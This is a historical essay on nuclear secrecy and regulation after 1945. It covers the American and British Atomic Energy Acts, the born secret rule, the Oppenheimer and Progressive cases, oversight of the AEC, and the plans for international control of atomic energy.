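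The wartime project had worked in much the same way. Relyea reports that by August 1945 its security staff had investigated about 400,000 employees, cleared about 600 companies, and looked into more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people. Groves also divided knowledge into compartments, so that each worker learned only what the job required.

Civilians started the compartments that scientists later blamed on the Army. Physicists began voluntarily withholding papers on fission in 1940, with Leo Szilard the most active among them. The civilian research committee that Bush led then adopted a compartment rule to convince sceptical officers that academics could keep secrets. Groves enforced the rule strictly, and also used it to keep his laboratory leaders focused. He testified in 1954 that if he had told them about the whole project, they would have been "frittering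 from one thing to another".

Szilard told senators in December 1945 that compartmentalisation had kept American scientists from realising, in the autumn of 1940, that they could separate enough uranium 235 for a bomb. British scientists, who worked without such barriers, reached that conclusion and passed it on in the middle of 1941. Szilard believed that without the delay the United States could have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Nobody can test that, and he was a determined critic of Army control, but the British did reach the conclusion first. He also said that colleagues had deliberately broken the rules by dropping into his office to tell him things he was not supposed to know.

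### The Oppenheimer hearing

The Act set out what the FBI had to investigate but not what should disqualify anyone. It provided for administrative review for employees whom the AEC dismissed, but did not mention consultants or contractors' staff. The best-known case under these rules was that of Robert Oppenheimer, who was an AEC consultant by 1953.

The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, after a former congressional staff director wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It examined his left-wing friendships before the war, his untruthful answers to wartime security officers, and his opposition in 1949 to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. All three members found him loyal, but two recommended against restoring his clearance. On 29 June, the day before his contract was due to expire,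 the AEC voted four to one not to restore it, citing his character and associations.

The wording of the statute made this result possible. Loyalty was only one of the three matters on which the FBI reported, and the AEC could deny Oppenheimer access if it was unwilling to say that his access was safe, even without finding that he had disclosed anything. In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision, saying that the AEC had followed a flawed process that broke its own regulations.

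Congress rewrote the clearance rules in the 1954 Act, two months after the AEC's decision. The Civil Service Commission took over routine investigations and passed doubtful cases to the FBI. The AEC could vary the depth of an investigation with the importance of the data. In 1955 the AEC began to issue access permits to firms that wanted restricted data on civil uses of atomic energy. It also created a limited "L" clearance, below the full "Q" clearance, for less sensitive material.

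These changes gave more people access to the data, but also meant that more people were investigated. Private companies now had to have their engineers vetted for work unrelated to defence. One commentator whom Relyea quotes observed that a clearance had become in many respects "equivalent to a license" to work in the field, and asked whether officials should be able to refuse one because of the political views of an applicant's parents, spouse or friends.

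### Britain's section 11

Under section 11 of Britain's Atomic Energy Act 1946, it was an offence to communicate information that the speaker knew described plant for producing or using atomic energy, unless the Minister of Supply had consented. The offence covered existing and proposed plant, its purpose and method of operation, and any process that ran in it. It did not cover ordinary industrial equipment unless the information revealed its use for atomic energy.

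Parliament restricted the Minister as well as scientists. He could not withhold consent to disclosure if he was satisfied that the information was "not of importance for purposes of defence", and he could exempt whole classes of information by order. Once information had lawfully reached the general public, anyone could repeat it, an assurance that Congress did not give Americans.

Labour backbenchers forced the government to explain the clause on 11 October 1946 (Hansard, 1946). The bill had originally contained a subsection meant to protect scientists, but they complained that it left them to judge when they were breaking the law. The government replaced it with the Minister's duty to consent. Raymond Blackburn pointed out that the new duty was worded as a cautious double negative. He asked what a minister would have done if Otto Hahn's 1938 discovery of nuclear fission had come to him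 for approval. He expected that the minister could not have been "satisfied" that it was harmless, because nobody could tell where it might lead.

Blackburn asked Wilmot, the Minister, to promise to withhold information only if it was reasonably likely to help in producing weapons. Wilmot accepted the wording in full. He also promised an order freeing the ordinary tools of nuclear physics, and said he would consider extending it to the results of work done with them. The promise about weapons was never written into the Act, so later ministers were bound only by the Act's double negative.

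Arthur Palmer, the member for Wimbledon, objected to the word "proposed" in the clause. He gave the example of an expert in nuclear physics, working independently at a university, who sketches a new idea and takes it to a friend in another field for advice. The sketch would count as a proposed plant, and the expert could be prosecuted for sharing it. Palmer doubted that the police could enforce such a rule intelligently, and he feared that scientists would wait months for a ministry's permission. He and his colleagues had tried to draft a better rule but gave up because the border between safe and dangerous knowledge kept moving. He wanted to drop the clause and rely on the Official Secrets Act.

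Wilmot answered that the Official Secrets Act applied only to information from official sources. Without the new clause, somebody who learned about atomic plant in any other way could tell anybody, and the government would not accept that. He thought the restriction was narrow, since it did not cover any basic science. A minister could loosen it but not tighten it, and as applications came in, people would learn what to expect from a kind of case law. Like Law, he also argued that an international agreement would need control at home.

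Blackburn doubted the claim of necessity because the government had taken more than a year to introduce the bill. If this gap had exposed vital secrets, ministers had left them exposed all that time. Wilmot had no real reply.

Edward Shackleton made the opposite complaint, that the clause would not work. Because it punished only people who knew what they were describing, a careful author could publish the details without revealing that they concerned atomic energy. Wilmot admitted this risk but accepted it, because he could not defend prosecuting people who had done wrong without knowing it. His deputy, Arthur Woodburn, overstated the protection when he told members that the clause did not affect honest scientists at all. Blackburn corrected him, pointing out that the Crown had to prove only that a scientist had knowingly communicated the information, not that the state was endangered.

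Members pressed hardest on their own access to information. Palmer asked what would happen to an official who saw serious blunders and wanted to show a Member of Parliament the evidence, which might include details of a plant. Wilmot said the official would have to ask the Minister for permission, and that a minister mean enough to refuse would not last long. This was a poor safeguard, because the official could not give the House those details without committing the offence, and members would have had trouble judging whether the refusal was justified. William Warbey suggested a select committee that could hear such complaints in confidence, but the government did not include this in the bill.

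Blackburn concluded that the clause established "control over the mind". He and his colleagues let it through as a gesture to Wilmot, whom they trusted, though they said his arguments had not convinced them. The House of Lords made one practical change on 29 October, according to Hansard (1946). Lord Cherwell had noticed that the clause might stop approved scientists in the same department from talking to each other, so the government added an exception for people the Minister had authorised to receive information on the subject.

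### A physicist with a discovery

Suppose that in 1947 a university physicist with no government contract or clearance works out a better way to arrange uranium in a reactor, using only published papers. The physicist wants to send the result to a journal.

In the United States, the physicist's result is restricted data as soon as it exists, because it concerns both producing fissionable material and using it for power. The physicist has broken no law by deriving it, since research needed no licence. But showing the draft to a colleague counts as communicating the data, as does publishing it. Whether that is a crime depends on the physicist's state of mind. A physicist who wants scientific credit does not intend to injure the United States or help another country. A prosecutor could still argue that the physicist had "reason to believe" that the data would be used to secure an advantage to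 a foreign nation, because foreign governments read physics journals and a better reactor is useful to any of them. The defence would reply that Congress wrote "will be utilized", which requires more than a possibility.

The physicist could not safely keep quiet either. The duty to report inventions to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) covered the reactor because it would make plutonium, and wilfully failing to report it could bring two years in prison. The safest course was to send the paper to the AEC and wait for a decision, for which Congress had set no deadline.

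If Wilmot's account of the secrecy clause was right, a physicist in Britain could publish the theory behind a reactor without permission. He would need the Minister's consent to publish a drawing of the reactor or a description of how it would run, whatever his motive. The Minister would have to consent if he was satisfied that the design had no importance for defence, but a design for a reactor that makes plutonium would seldom meet that condition. The physicist could freely repeat a design that an American journal had already lawfully published.

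If the discovery were a principle of bomb design, a defence lawyer could have pointed out that the American Act of 1946 referred only to the "manufacture or utilization" of weapons. Congress did not add the word "design" until 1954. But the phrase "all data concerning" manufacture would probably have covered the discovery anyway. The British position is less certain. Section 11 covered plant, and a court would have had to decide whether a bomb was a plant for using atomic energy. If it was not, the section did not cover the physicist's idea, and by Wilmot's own account neither did the Official Secrets Act. Wilmot defended the section as filling a gap, but it may not have covered the most dangerous knowledge.

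### Penalties

Congress graded the punishment by the offence and by what the offender intended. Parliament had one scale for every offence under its Act.

| Offence | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing, acquiring, removing or destroying restricted data | Intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment if the jury recommends it; otherwise 20 years and $20,000 |
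| The same | Intent to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | 20 years and $20,000 |
| Disclosing restricted data | Reason to believe that it will be used for either purpose | 10 years and $10,000 |
| Owning a production plant, or making fissionable material or a weapon, without authority | Wilful | 5 years and $10,000 |
| Breaking any other provision, or the AEC's rules on reports, inspection and safety | Wilful | 2 years and $5,000 |
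| Any offence under the British Act | As each section defined it | 5 years and £500 |

Intent to injure the United States also raised the penalties for lesser American offences. Building a bomb with that intent could bring death, again only if the jury recommended it, and breaking a reporting rule with that intent could bring twenty years in prison.

Under the 1946 law, a person who privately built an atomic weapon with no wish to hurt anybody faced five years in prison, while a person who told somebody how to build one, with reason to believe that a foreign country would use the information, faced ten. Congress was thinking of spies, and no private person could have built a bomb at the time without stealing material that the government owned.

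British courts could also try minor cases without a jury, with a maximum penalty of three months in prison and a £100 fine. The £500 limit did not apply to companies, which a court could fine as much as it thought just. Directors shared a company's guilt unless they could prove that they had not agreed to the offence and had taken proper care to prevent it. Parliament protected the firms that inspectors visited by applying the same penalties to anyone who disclosed, without authority, information obtained under the Act's powers.

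Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives the May-Johnson bill's penalties for security violations as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, but other accounts put the fine at $10,000. The smaller fine would match the McMahon Act's fine for disclosing information with reason to believe it would cause harm, and the larger would be five times the highest fine in that Act. The ten-year term is not in dispute. Scientists had protested against it, but the McMahon Act kept ten years as a middle-range penalty and also allowed twenty years, life imprisonment and death. The scientists did gain a definition of the crime that required either bad intent or reason to foresee the harm.

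Congress also required the FBI to investigate every violation of the Act. Nobody could prosecute an offence under section 10 until the Attorney General had advised the AEC about it and expressly directed the prosecution. In England and Wales, prosecutions under section 11 needed the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Requiring one official's approval guards against reckless charges, but it also makes a scientist's risk of prosecution depend on that official's policy, which may change when a successor takes over.

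If the AEC judged that somebody was about to break the Act, it could ask a court for an injunction without the Attorney General's direction. A judge decides whether to grant an injunction, which can stop a publication before anyone reads it, whereas a prosecutor must convince a jury after the event.

### Prosecutions

The government has rarely used the criminal provisions. The most famous atomic spies of the period, Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, stood trial under the Espionage Act of 1917 for a conspiracy that began during the war. That act let the judge impose death without a jury recommendation. In June 1953 Justice William O. Douglas halted their executions so that the courts could consider whether the 1946 Act, which required such a recommendation, should have applied. Two days later the full Supreme Court overruled him, holding that the 1946 Act had not displaced the Espionage Act, and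 the government executed them that evening. Congress had written into section 10 that it did not exclude other applicable laws. Prosecutors could therefore avoid the jury requirement by charging spies under the Espionage Act.

Prosecutors later used the provisions as Congress intended. In 2022 a federal court sentenced Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, to more than nineteen years in prison for conspiring to pass restricted data about submarine reactors to a foreign country. He held a clearance and had taken the data from his work, so an ordinary secrecy law would also have applied to him.

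### Restricted data outside the government

Officials usually controlled private citizens by asking them to comply. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates and 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s four companies were researching gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, under AEC access permits. They stopped when the AEC asked. Such requests worked partly because people who refused could face penalties, and no court examined whether the AEC was right.

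Students could also produce restricted data. In 1976 Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, to show how easy it was. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, after the magazine refused to withhold it. The writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees. The government's lawyers conceded that much of the science was in the public domain, but argued that the danger lay in presenting together "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

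Goodale (1979) explained during the case, in *'Born Classified'*, that this theory was new because the government had to show only that the article met the definition of restricted data and that the magazine would publish it with the knowledge the Act required. The government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information, leaked it or taken it from the state.

The court in *United States v. The Progressive* granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension, and gave little weight to what the magazine knew. According to Zhang and Henderson, once the government had shown that the information could do harm, Judge Warren took it as given that the magazine had reason to believe the article would injure the United States. If other courts followed him, the knowledge requirement, which was the main protection Congress had given innocent speakers, would almost disappear. To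 show that a publisher had reason to believe in the danger, the government would only have to persuade a judge that the danger existed, and its experts would usually know more about that than anyone else in court. Zhang and Henderson argue that the same reasoning could apply to the output of AI models.

The injunction failed because others published essentially the same information while the case was pending. The government then dropped the suit, and the court lifted the order. No appeal court ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to control information that a private citizen has worked out independently. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, this was the only time the government had taken a noncompliant private party to court over restricted data.

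The case exposed a weakness in the born secret rule. If a secret can be worked out from known facts, it lasts only until someone else combines them. An injunction also confirms to everyone that the combination is correct. Morland's readers might have doubted his article if the government had not gone to court to call it dangerous.

### Releasing secrets and taking them back

By then officials had been releasing restricted data for a quarter of a century. In 1954 Congress let the AEC publish anything that posed no "undue risk", a looser test than before, and required it to review its secrets continuously. Congress also let the AEC and the Defense Department move information about the military use of weapons into a separate category, so that officers with ordinary military clearances could see it. Under the new policy, the United States accepted that other countries would learn to build reactors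 and relied on safeguards to keep them from making bombs.

Officials read the 1954 Act to mean that they could never reclassify restricted data once they had declassified it. Some of what they released between 1955 and 1978 proved more useful to would-be weapons states than they had expected, and India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the worry. In 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's secrets, control some weapons and plant information that was no longer classified. The automatic secrecy of 1946 had been a crude way to prevent such mistakes, since officials who must justify every release are less likely to release something they shouldn't.

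The government has since limited the born secret rule as well. Under 1998 regulations, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can determine that privately generated information is restricted data, and must do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first used this power on 26 June 2001, for information on a method of separating isotopes with lasers. The statute's definition still applies automatically, but in practice a private researcher's work now becomes secret when one of these officials determines that it is restricted data.

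## Who supervises the regulator

Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had warned in 1945 that officials who write the secrecy rules can hide their own decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had that power, and it also employed, directly or through contractors, most of the people who knew enough to contradict it. Newspapers, courts and members of Congress had to start by asking the AEC itself if they wanted to know whether it was doing its job.

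Congress gave a few outsiders the right to see what the Atomic Energy Commission was doing. Parliament gave no one that right and relied on a minister to answer to the Commons for work he could refuse to describe.

### Soldiers or civilians

Few people in Washington in 1945 disputed that the state should control atomic energy, but there was a quarrel over who should run the monopoly. EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* cites the historians George Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, who found that many of the firmest supporters of a government monopoly were conservatives who had spent years attacking the New Deal.

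Under the May-Johnson bill, nine part-time commissioners would have chosen a full-time administrator to run the programme, and serving military officers could have held any of these posts. Many scientists expected the administrator to be a general. The commissioners would have struggled to control an administrator who dealt with the subject every day.

McMahon proposed full-time commissioners. Groves objected that more eminent people would serve if the work were part-time, according to Atomic Archive, and he also opposed McMahon's plan to keep the bombs in civilian custody. He was probably right that some eminent people would decline a full-time post. But part-time commissioners would have kept their other jobs, often with the AEC's own contractors.

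In March 1946 Senator Vandenberg, who had held up the May-Johnson bill, proposed a compromise in which the AEC would have to consult a military board on anything the board thought relevant to the common defence and security. McMahon opposed this, and after public protests the Senate committee limited the board to military applications. The House then voted to put one military representative on the commission itself. Time reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, rejected this and that the House gave way.

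The commissioners had to be civilians in practice, although Congress did not use the word in the rules for choosing them. It barred them from any other "business, vocation, or employment", which ruled out serving officers but not retired ones. It also reserved the post of director of the AEC's Division of Military Application for a member of the armed forces.

### What each American check could stop

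The President appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and had to tell the Senate what experience qualified each nominee. He could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and so not for refusing an applicant he favoured. This protected the AEC from political pressure but made a bad policy harder to stop. The President's main remedy was to wait for commissioners' terms to expire. Congress planned for one five-year term to end each year after the first two years, which would have let a president fill four of the five seats in a single presidential term.

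The President had much more control over weapons. The AEC could make bombs only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year, and he could order it to hand them to the armed forces. He also appointed the general manager, who ran the AEC day to day and had no similar protection against dismissal.

The President appointed the nine civilians on the General Advisory Committee for six-year terms. They chose their own chairman, met at least four times a year and advised the AEC on scientific and technical matters. They could warn the AEC against a technical blunder, but could not delay a decision or appeal against it. In October 1949 the committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Three of the five commissioners also opposed the programme, but Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead. The board that heard Oppenheimer's security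 case in 1954 examined his advice, and other advisers could see that their own advice might one day count against them.

The armed forces had a stronger position. The Secretaries of War and the Navy appointed the Military Liaison Committee and chose its size. The AEC had to consult the committee and keep it fully informed about everything the committee considered relevant to military applications, including bomb storage and the secrecy of weapons data. If the committee thought an AEC action, plan or failure to act would harm the forces' work, it could complain to the two Secretaries. Either of them could take the complaint to the President, whose decision was final.

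The Military Liaison Committee was the only advisory body that could force a decision from somebody above the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It could stop the AEC from neglecting weapons, but nobody had a similar right to complain that the AEC was neglecting reactor research or public health. The military therefore had more influence over the AEC than the scientists who had defeated its bid for control.

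Congress kept the widest powers of inquiry for itself. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could summon witnesses, demand documents and hire its own experts, and every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it. It could learn about a bad decision early and change the law to prevent another. But its members could not make the secrets public, so the rest of Congress usually had to take their word. The AEC also wrote its own reports to the whole of Congress every January and July.

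The committee oversaw a large and fast-growing agency. According to EBSCO, the AEC's budget grew fourfold between 1947 and 1952, by which time it had more invested in plant than General Motors. Congress had also weakened the ordinary controls on this spending. It could let the AEC account for part of its money on its own certificate alone, and the President could exempt particular AEC actions from the laws on government contracts.

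Relying on one committee also had risks. In early 1953, ten weeks into a new Congress, Time's *Dangerous Deadlock* reported that the Joint Committee's oversight was weakening because senators and representatives could not agree on who should chair it. Every chairman had been a senator, and House members insisted there had been an understanding to alternate between the chambers.

The courts supplied the last check. In June 1946 Congress had passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for federal agencies. Congress applied the act's provisions on court review to the AEC from the start. A court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary, breaks a statute or ignores a required procedure, but it cannot review decisions that a law leaves to an agency's discretion. Because Congress had made so many licences depend on "the opinion of the Commission", the AEC could argue that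 the courts had no power to review those licensing decisions.

Congress gave property owners a clearer remedy. Those who thought the AEC had offered too little for material or a patent could take half the offer at once and sue for the rest of what they believed they were owed. A firm that the AEC refused a licence had no such specific right, and members of the public who feared an accident had to persuade a court that they could sue.

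### Britain's minister and his unnamed advisers

British members of Parliament could see the American arrangements and asked for something much weaker. Either House could annul an order of the Minister of Supply within forty days to stop him from bringing too many activities under licence, but members had no control over anything he did without an order. People whose mineral rights he wanted to take had better protection. He had to advertise the order and notify them, and they could bring about a local inquiry by objecting.

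In the second reading debate on 8 October, Arthur Palmer asked for a statutory committee of experts whose advice the Minister would have to seek but need not follow. According to Hansard, Palmer expected the Minister to object that he already took the best advice, and replied that the departmental experts were "his creatures" and could not stand up to him. He also expected the Minister to say that nothing should come between him and the House of Commons. Palmer called this argument "extraordinarily weak", because members had neither the time nor, given the secrecy, the information to criticise the Minister usefully.

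Wilmot said that a fixed committee would become a screen between the Minister and Parliament, and that the work drew on so many fields that a committee of everyone he consulted would be a mass meeting. He added that a committee under Sir John Anderson, a former minister, already advised the government on general policy. He also welcomed Eric Fletcher's suggestion that ministers report progress to the House from time to time.

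Raymond Blackburn tried again on 11 October with a clause to create a General Advisory Council of at least seven people. The Atomic Scientists' Association and the Association of Scientific Workers supported him. According to Hansard, he told the House that it was giving one unadvised minister probably "the greatest control ever operated by any one man in peacetime" in Britain. The scientists were willing to let the Minister choose the council's members, provided that he published the names.

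Blackburn also suspected that the government was refusing because ministers feared that scientists on a public council would resign in protest, over politics as well as science. If he was right, the dispute over names was the most important part of the debate, because a council that can only advise has little power except the threat of public resignation, and an adviser whose name is not public cannot make that threat.

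Wilmot replied that a minister could hide behind a council by saying he had only followed its advice. He thought his better argument was that a council would "ossify", because its members would be famous scientists, while the best ideas might come from young or unorthodox ones. Sir Patrick Hannon, one of the longest-serving members, asked how a council would prevent Wilmot from consulting anybody else. Wilmot said that if he could still consult others, the council would be redundant.

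Wilmot then promised that panels of scientific advisers would be a permanent part of the department's work, and he trusted that his words would bind his successors. Palmer asked whether he would publish the panels' names. Wilmot thought not, because changes in the list might show which way the work was going and some advisers might prefer to remain anonymous.

Edward Shackleton was not satisfied and wanted a body to look into how the industry was run. He said the government was proposing to run an industry "without any check at all", although Labour had always promised that public boards would manage nationalised industries. Wilfrid Vernon, another Labour member, distinguished an independent council from advisers whom a minister calls in one at a time and can ignore when their views do not suit him. Fletcher sided with Wilmot because he thought only a minister with full responsibility could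 consult people freely. Blackburn still thought Wilmot had not answered the arguments, but he did not force a vote, and the House rejected the clause.

The Lords did not revive it. Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's former scientific adviser, said that Britain had so few nuclear physicists that nearly all would end up on some panel anyway. He added that enough members of Parliament knew some science to make the Minister's life a burden if he ignored scientific opinion, according to Hansard (1946).

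Wilmot had told the Commons that Parliament must keep up "the most active continuous vigilance" over atomic energy. Within three months, in January 1947, a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British atomic bomb, giving Parliament no chance to scrutinise the decision. Parliament learned of the work in May 1948, from a brief reply to a parliamentary question. An advisory council might not have changed the decision, but its members would have had to know about the work, and one could have resigned. In 1954 Parliament moved the project from the ministry to a public corporation, the Atomic Energy Authority, which was closer to what Shackleton had wanted.

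### Promoting and regulating at once

In the same Lords debate, the Liberal peer Viscount Samuel noted that the British Minister had a duty both to promote atomic energy and to control it, and called these "cross-purposes". Promoting a technology makes it harder to control, and strict control slows its development. This difficulty affected both countries.

In the United States the conflict became serious after 1954, when Congress opened reactors to private companies. The AEC then had to make weapons, encourage a commercial industry and protect the public from that industry. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that one agency could not do all three, and that the AEC gradually lost public confidence because it put its military and promotional work first. This conclusion carries some weight because Walker and Wellock wrote as official historians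 of the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory work.

The commissioners knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry, but they also worried about discouraging investors. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill atomic power at birth. Nobody had enough experience with power reactors to say which rules were unnecessary, so the AEC judged each application separately, with help from its staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts.

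The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed reactors in two steps. A company could get a construction permit if there was "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant without undue risk, even if some safety questions remained open. It needed a second licence before it could load fuel. This gave the AEC time to study a new design while the company built it, but it also meant the AEC would make its final decision on safety after the company had spent its money.

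For most of the 1950s, the Joint Committee pushed the AEC to move quickly rather than cautiously. Its Democratic majority thought the AEC relied too much on private companies and was letting Britain and the Soviet Union get ahead. In 1956 two of its members, Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, proposed that the AEC build six pilot power plants itself, each of a different design. Congress narrowly defeated the bill, but the committee's impatience put the AEC under great pressure to show results.

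The Joint Committee was well informed about the AEC and could be very hostile to it, particularly during a feud between the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and Senator Clinton Anderson. But the committee disagreed with the AEC mainly about who should build the reactors and how fast, and it seldom asked whether the country should build them more slowly. *Time* had praised it as "an effective board of directors" for the atomic programme, and like a board, it wanted its enterprise to grow. Power Magazine is more critical, arguing that by creating the committee, Congress blurred the line between legislative and executive authority and caused endless trouble for the programme.

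### The Detroit reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from Detroit. A fast breeder makes more fissionable material than it consumes, and nobody had run one on this scale. The safeguards committee advised that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could operate safely at that site, but the AEC issued a construction permit in August.

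For once the Joint Committee intervened on the side of caution. The AEC would give the Joint Committee's members the advisers' report only if they kept it confidential, and they refused. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act made the safeguards committee a statutory body, required it to publish its reports on licence applications and required public hearings on reactors. The Act's main purpose was to protect the industry from the cost of a major accident by limiting its liability and promising government money for victims.

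Labour unions whose members lived and worked near the site challenged the permit in court. In 1960 a federal appeals court agreed that the AEC had to settle the question of safety before it allowed construction. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 1961, by seven votes to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*. The majority held that the AEC could wait to make its definite finding on safety until the company applied for an operating licence.

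The majority gave weight to the AEC's consistent reading of the law. The AEC had told the Joint Committee about its two-step procedure, and Congress had left the procedure unchanged, which the majority treated as "de facto acquiescence". Congress had created the committee to watch the AEC, but the committee's silence made the AEC harder to challenge in court. Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented with Justice Hugo Black, objected that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, the pressure to license it would favour the company over the public.

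The reactor went into operation, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted. The accident harmed nobody outside the plant, but it showed that the AEC's assurance had been less well founded than it sounded. It does not prove that the advisers were right in 1956, since they had asked for more information and had not predicted this fault.

### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the AEC

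The courts were stricter when Congress gave them a more specific duty to enforce. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its major decisions. The AEC wrote rules that called for as little of this as possible. Its hearing boards did not have to consider environmental questions unless somebody raised them, and the AEC accepted other agencies' certificates on matters such as water quality instead of making its own assessment.

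Opponents of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, sued over the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules for environmental review. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC* that the rules broke the new National Environmental Policy Act. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the Act. The AEC did not appeal, and had to rewrite its rules and reassess many plants, which delayed new licences.

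The judges left the safety of Calvert Cliffs to the AEC, deferring to it as much as the Supreme Court had in 1961. But they enforced a duty to consider certain facts in the open, and a judge can check whether an agency has done that without expertise in physics. The duty came from a general environmental law, so the AEC could not rely on the Joint Committee's approval of its practice. The AEC's discretion over safety had survived review for a quarter of a century, and the court limited it only after Congress had legislated on the environment.

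By then many critics wanted to separate the AEC's functions. In 1959 The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic Power* had already reported a committee's view that one organisation should not both set and enforce radiation standards, and had urged Congress to apply the same principle to the whole AEC. In 1972 and 1973 the AEC held long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor's fuel from melting, and some scientists from its own laboratories testified that its rules were inadequate.

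President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that the act split the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which both began work on 19 January 1975. The new research agency took over weapons and the promotion of nuclear power, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress abolished the Joint Committee that year.

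On its official blog, the NRC (2014) credits the separation with ensuring "credible oversight" of the industry, but this is its own assessment, and early evidence was less favorable. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and brought its habits with them. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down in March 1979, the commission President Carter appointed to investigate found that the AEC's old promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated.

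## Provisions for a later international agreement

Seven weeks before Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, American diplomats had asked the United Nations to create an international authority that would have taken over most of the AEC's work. Congress therefore included two provisions in case they succeeded. Section 8 let a later international agreement override the Act. Section 10(a)(1) barred the United States from exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed.

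### How the law would have given way

American courts rank treaties and federal statutes equally, so when the two conflict, the later one normally prevails. But many treaties have no effect inside the United States until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Without section 8, a treaty could have bound the United States under international law while the AEC went on owning and licensing as before.

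In Section 8 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US Congress set out in advance how a later international agreement would affect the Act. The section applied to any treaty that two-thirds of the voting senators approved, and to any later international agreement that Congress approved. Once the agreement was in force, any provision of the Act or action of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that conflicted with it would have "no further force or effect", to the extent of the conflict. The rest of the Act would have continued, and Congress would not have had to repeal anything. The AEC also had to give "maximum effect" to the agreement's policies in its own work.

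Congress did not say who would decide whether a provision conflicted with an agreement, so the AEC would have judged first and the courts afterwards. Congress also left unclear whether a cancelled provision would take effect again if the agreement collapsed. It settled that point in 1954 by specifying that a provision would have no effect only "during the time" that it conflicted.

The AEC could not exchange information on industrial uses with any other nation until Congress declared by joint resolution that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" had been established. A joint resolution has to pass both houses and normally needs the President's signature. Congress did not have to vote on one, even if an international system was working well. Its members were unlikely to hurry, since pollsters in late September 1945 had found that over 90 per cent of the congressmen they questioned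 opposed sharing atomic secrets with other nations, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's information office.

If a treaty had required the United States to disclose industrial information, section 8 would have overridden the ban without a joint resolution. A joint resolution was needed for sharing that no treaty required, such as helping an ally to build a reactor.

### The plan the law was waiting for

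Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King had set the same condition in their declaration of November 1945. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, they offered to share basic science with all nations but held back industrial information, because much of it would also help a country to make bombs. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. At Soviet insistence, the commission answered on security matters to the Security Council, where each of the five great powers had a veto.

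Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee recruited five consultants, including Oppenheimer, under the leadership of David Lilienthal, who ran the federal Tennessee Valley Authority. The consultants set out their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

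The consultants rejected a scheme in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check, because a uranium mine looks the same whatever its owner intends, and inspectors would have to prove a bad purpose. If only an international authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would itself be a warning. The consultants also thought that a body that only policed others would learn less about the technology than one that developed it.

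The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, own the plants that made fissionable material and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations and private firms could do other research, make isotopes and eventually run power reactors under the authority's licences. The authority would lease them fuel that it had "denatured", or mixed with other isotopes to make it harder to use in a bomb. Congress was writing much the same division between ownership and licensing into American law.

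The consultants wanted the international authority to take control in stages, beginning with raw materials. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists while the United States still had its plants and bombs, and the report set no date for ending American bomb production. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the information needed for the talks might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

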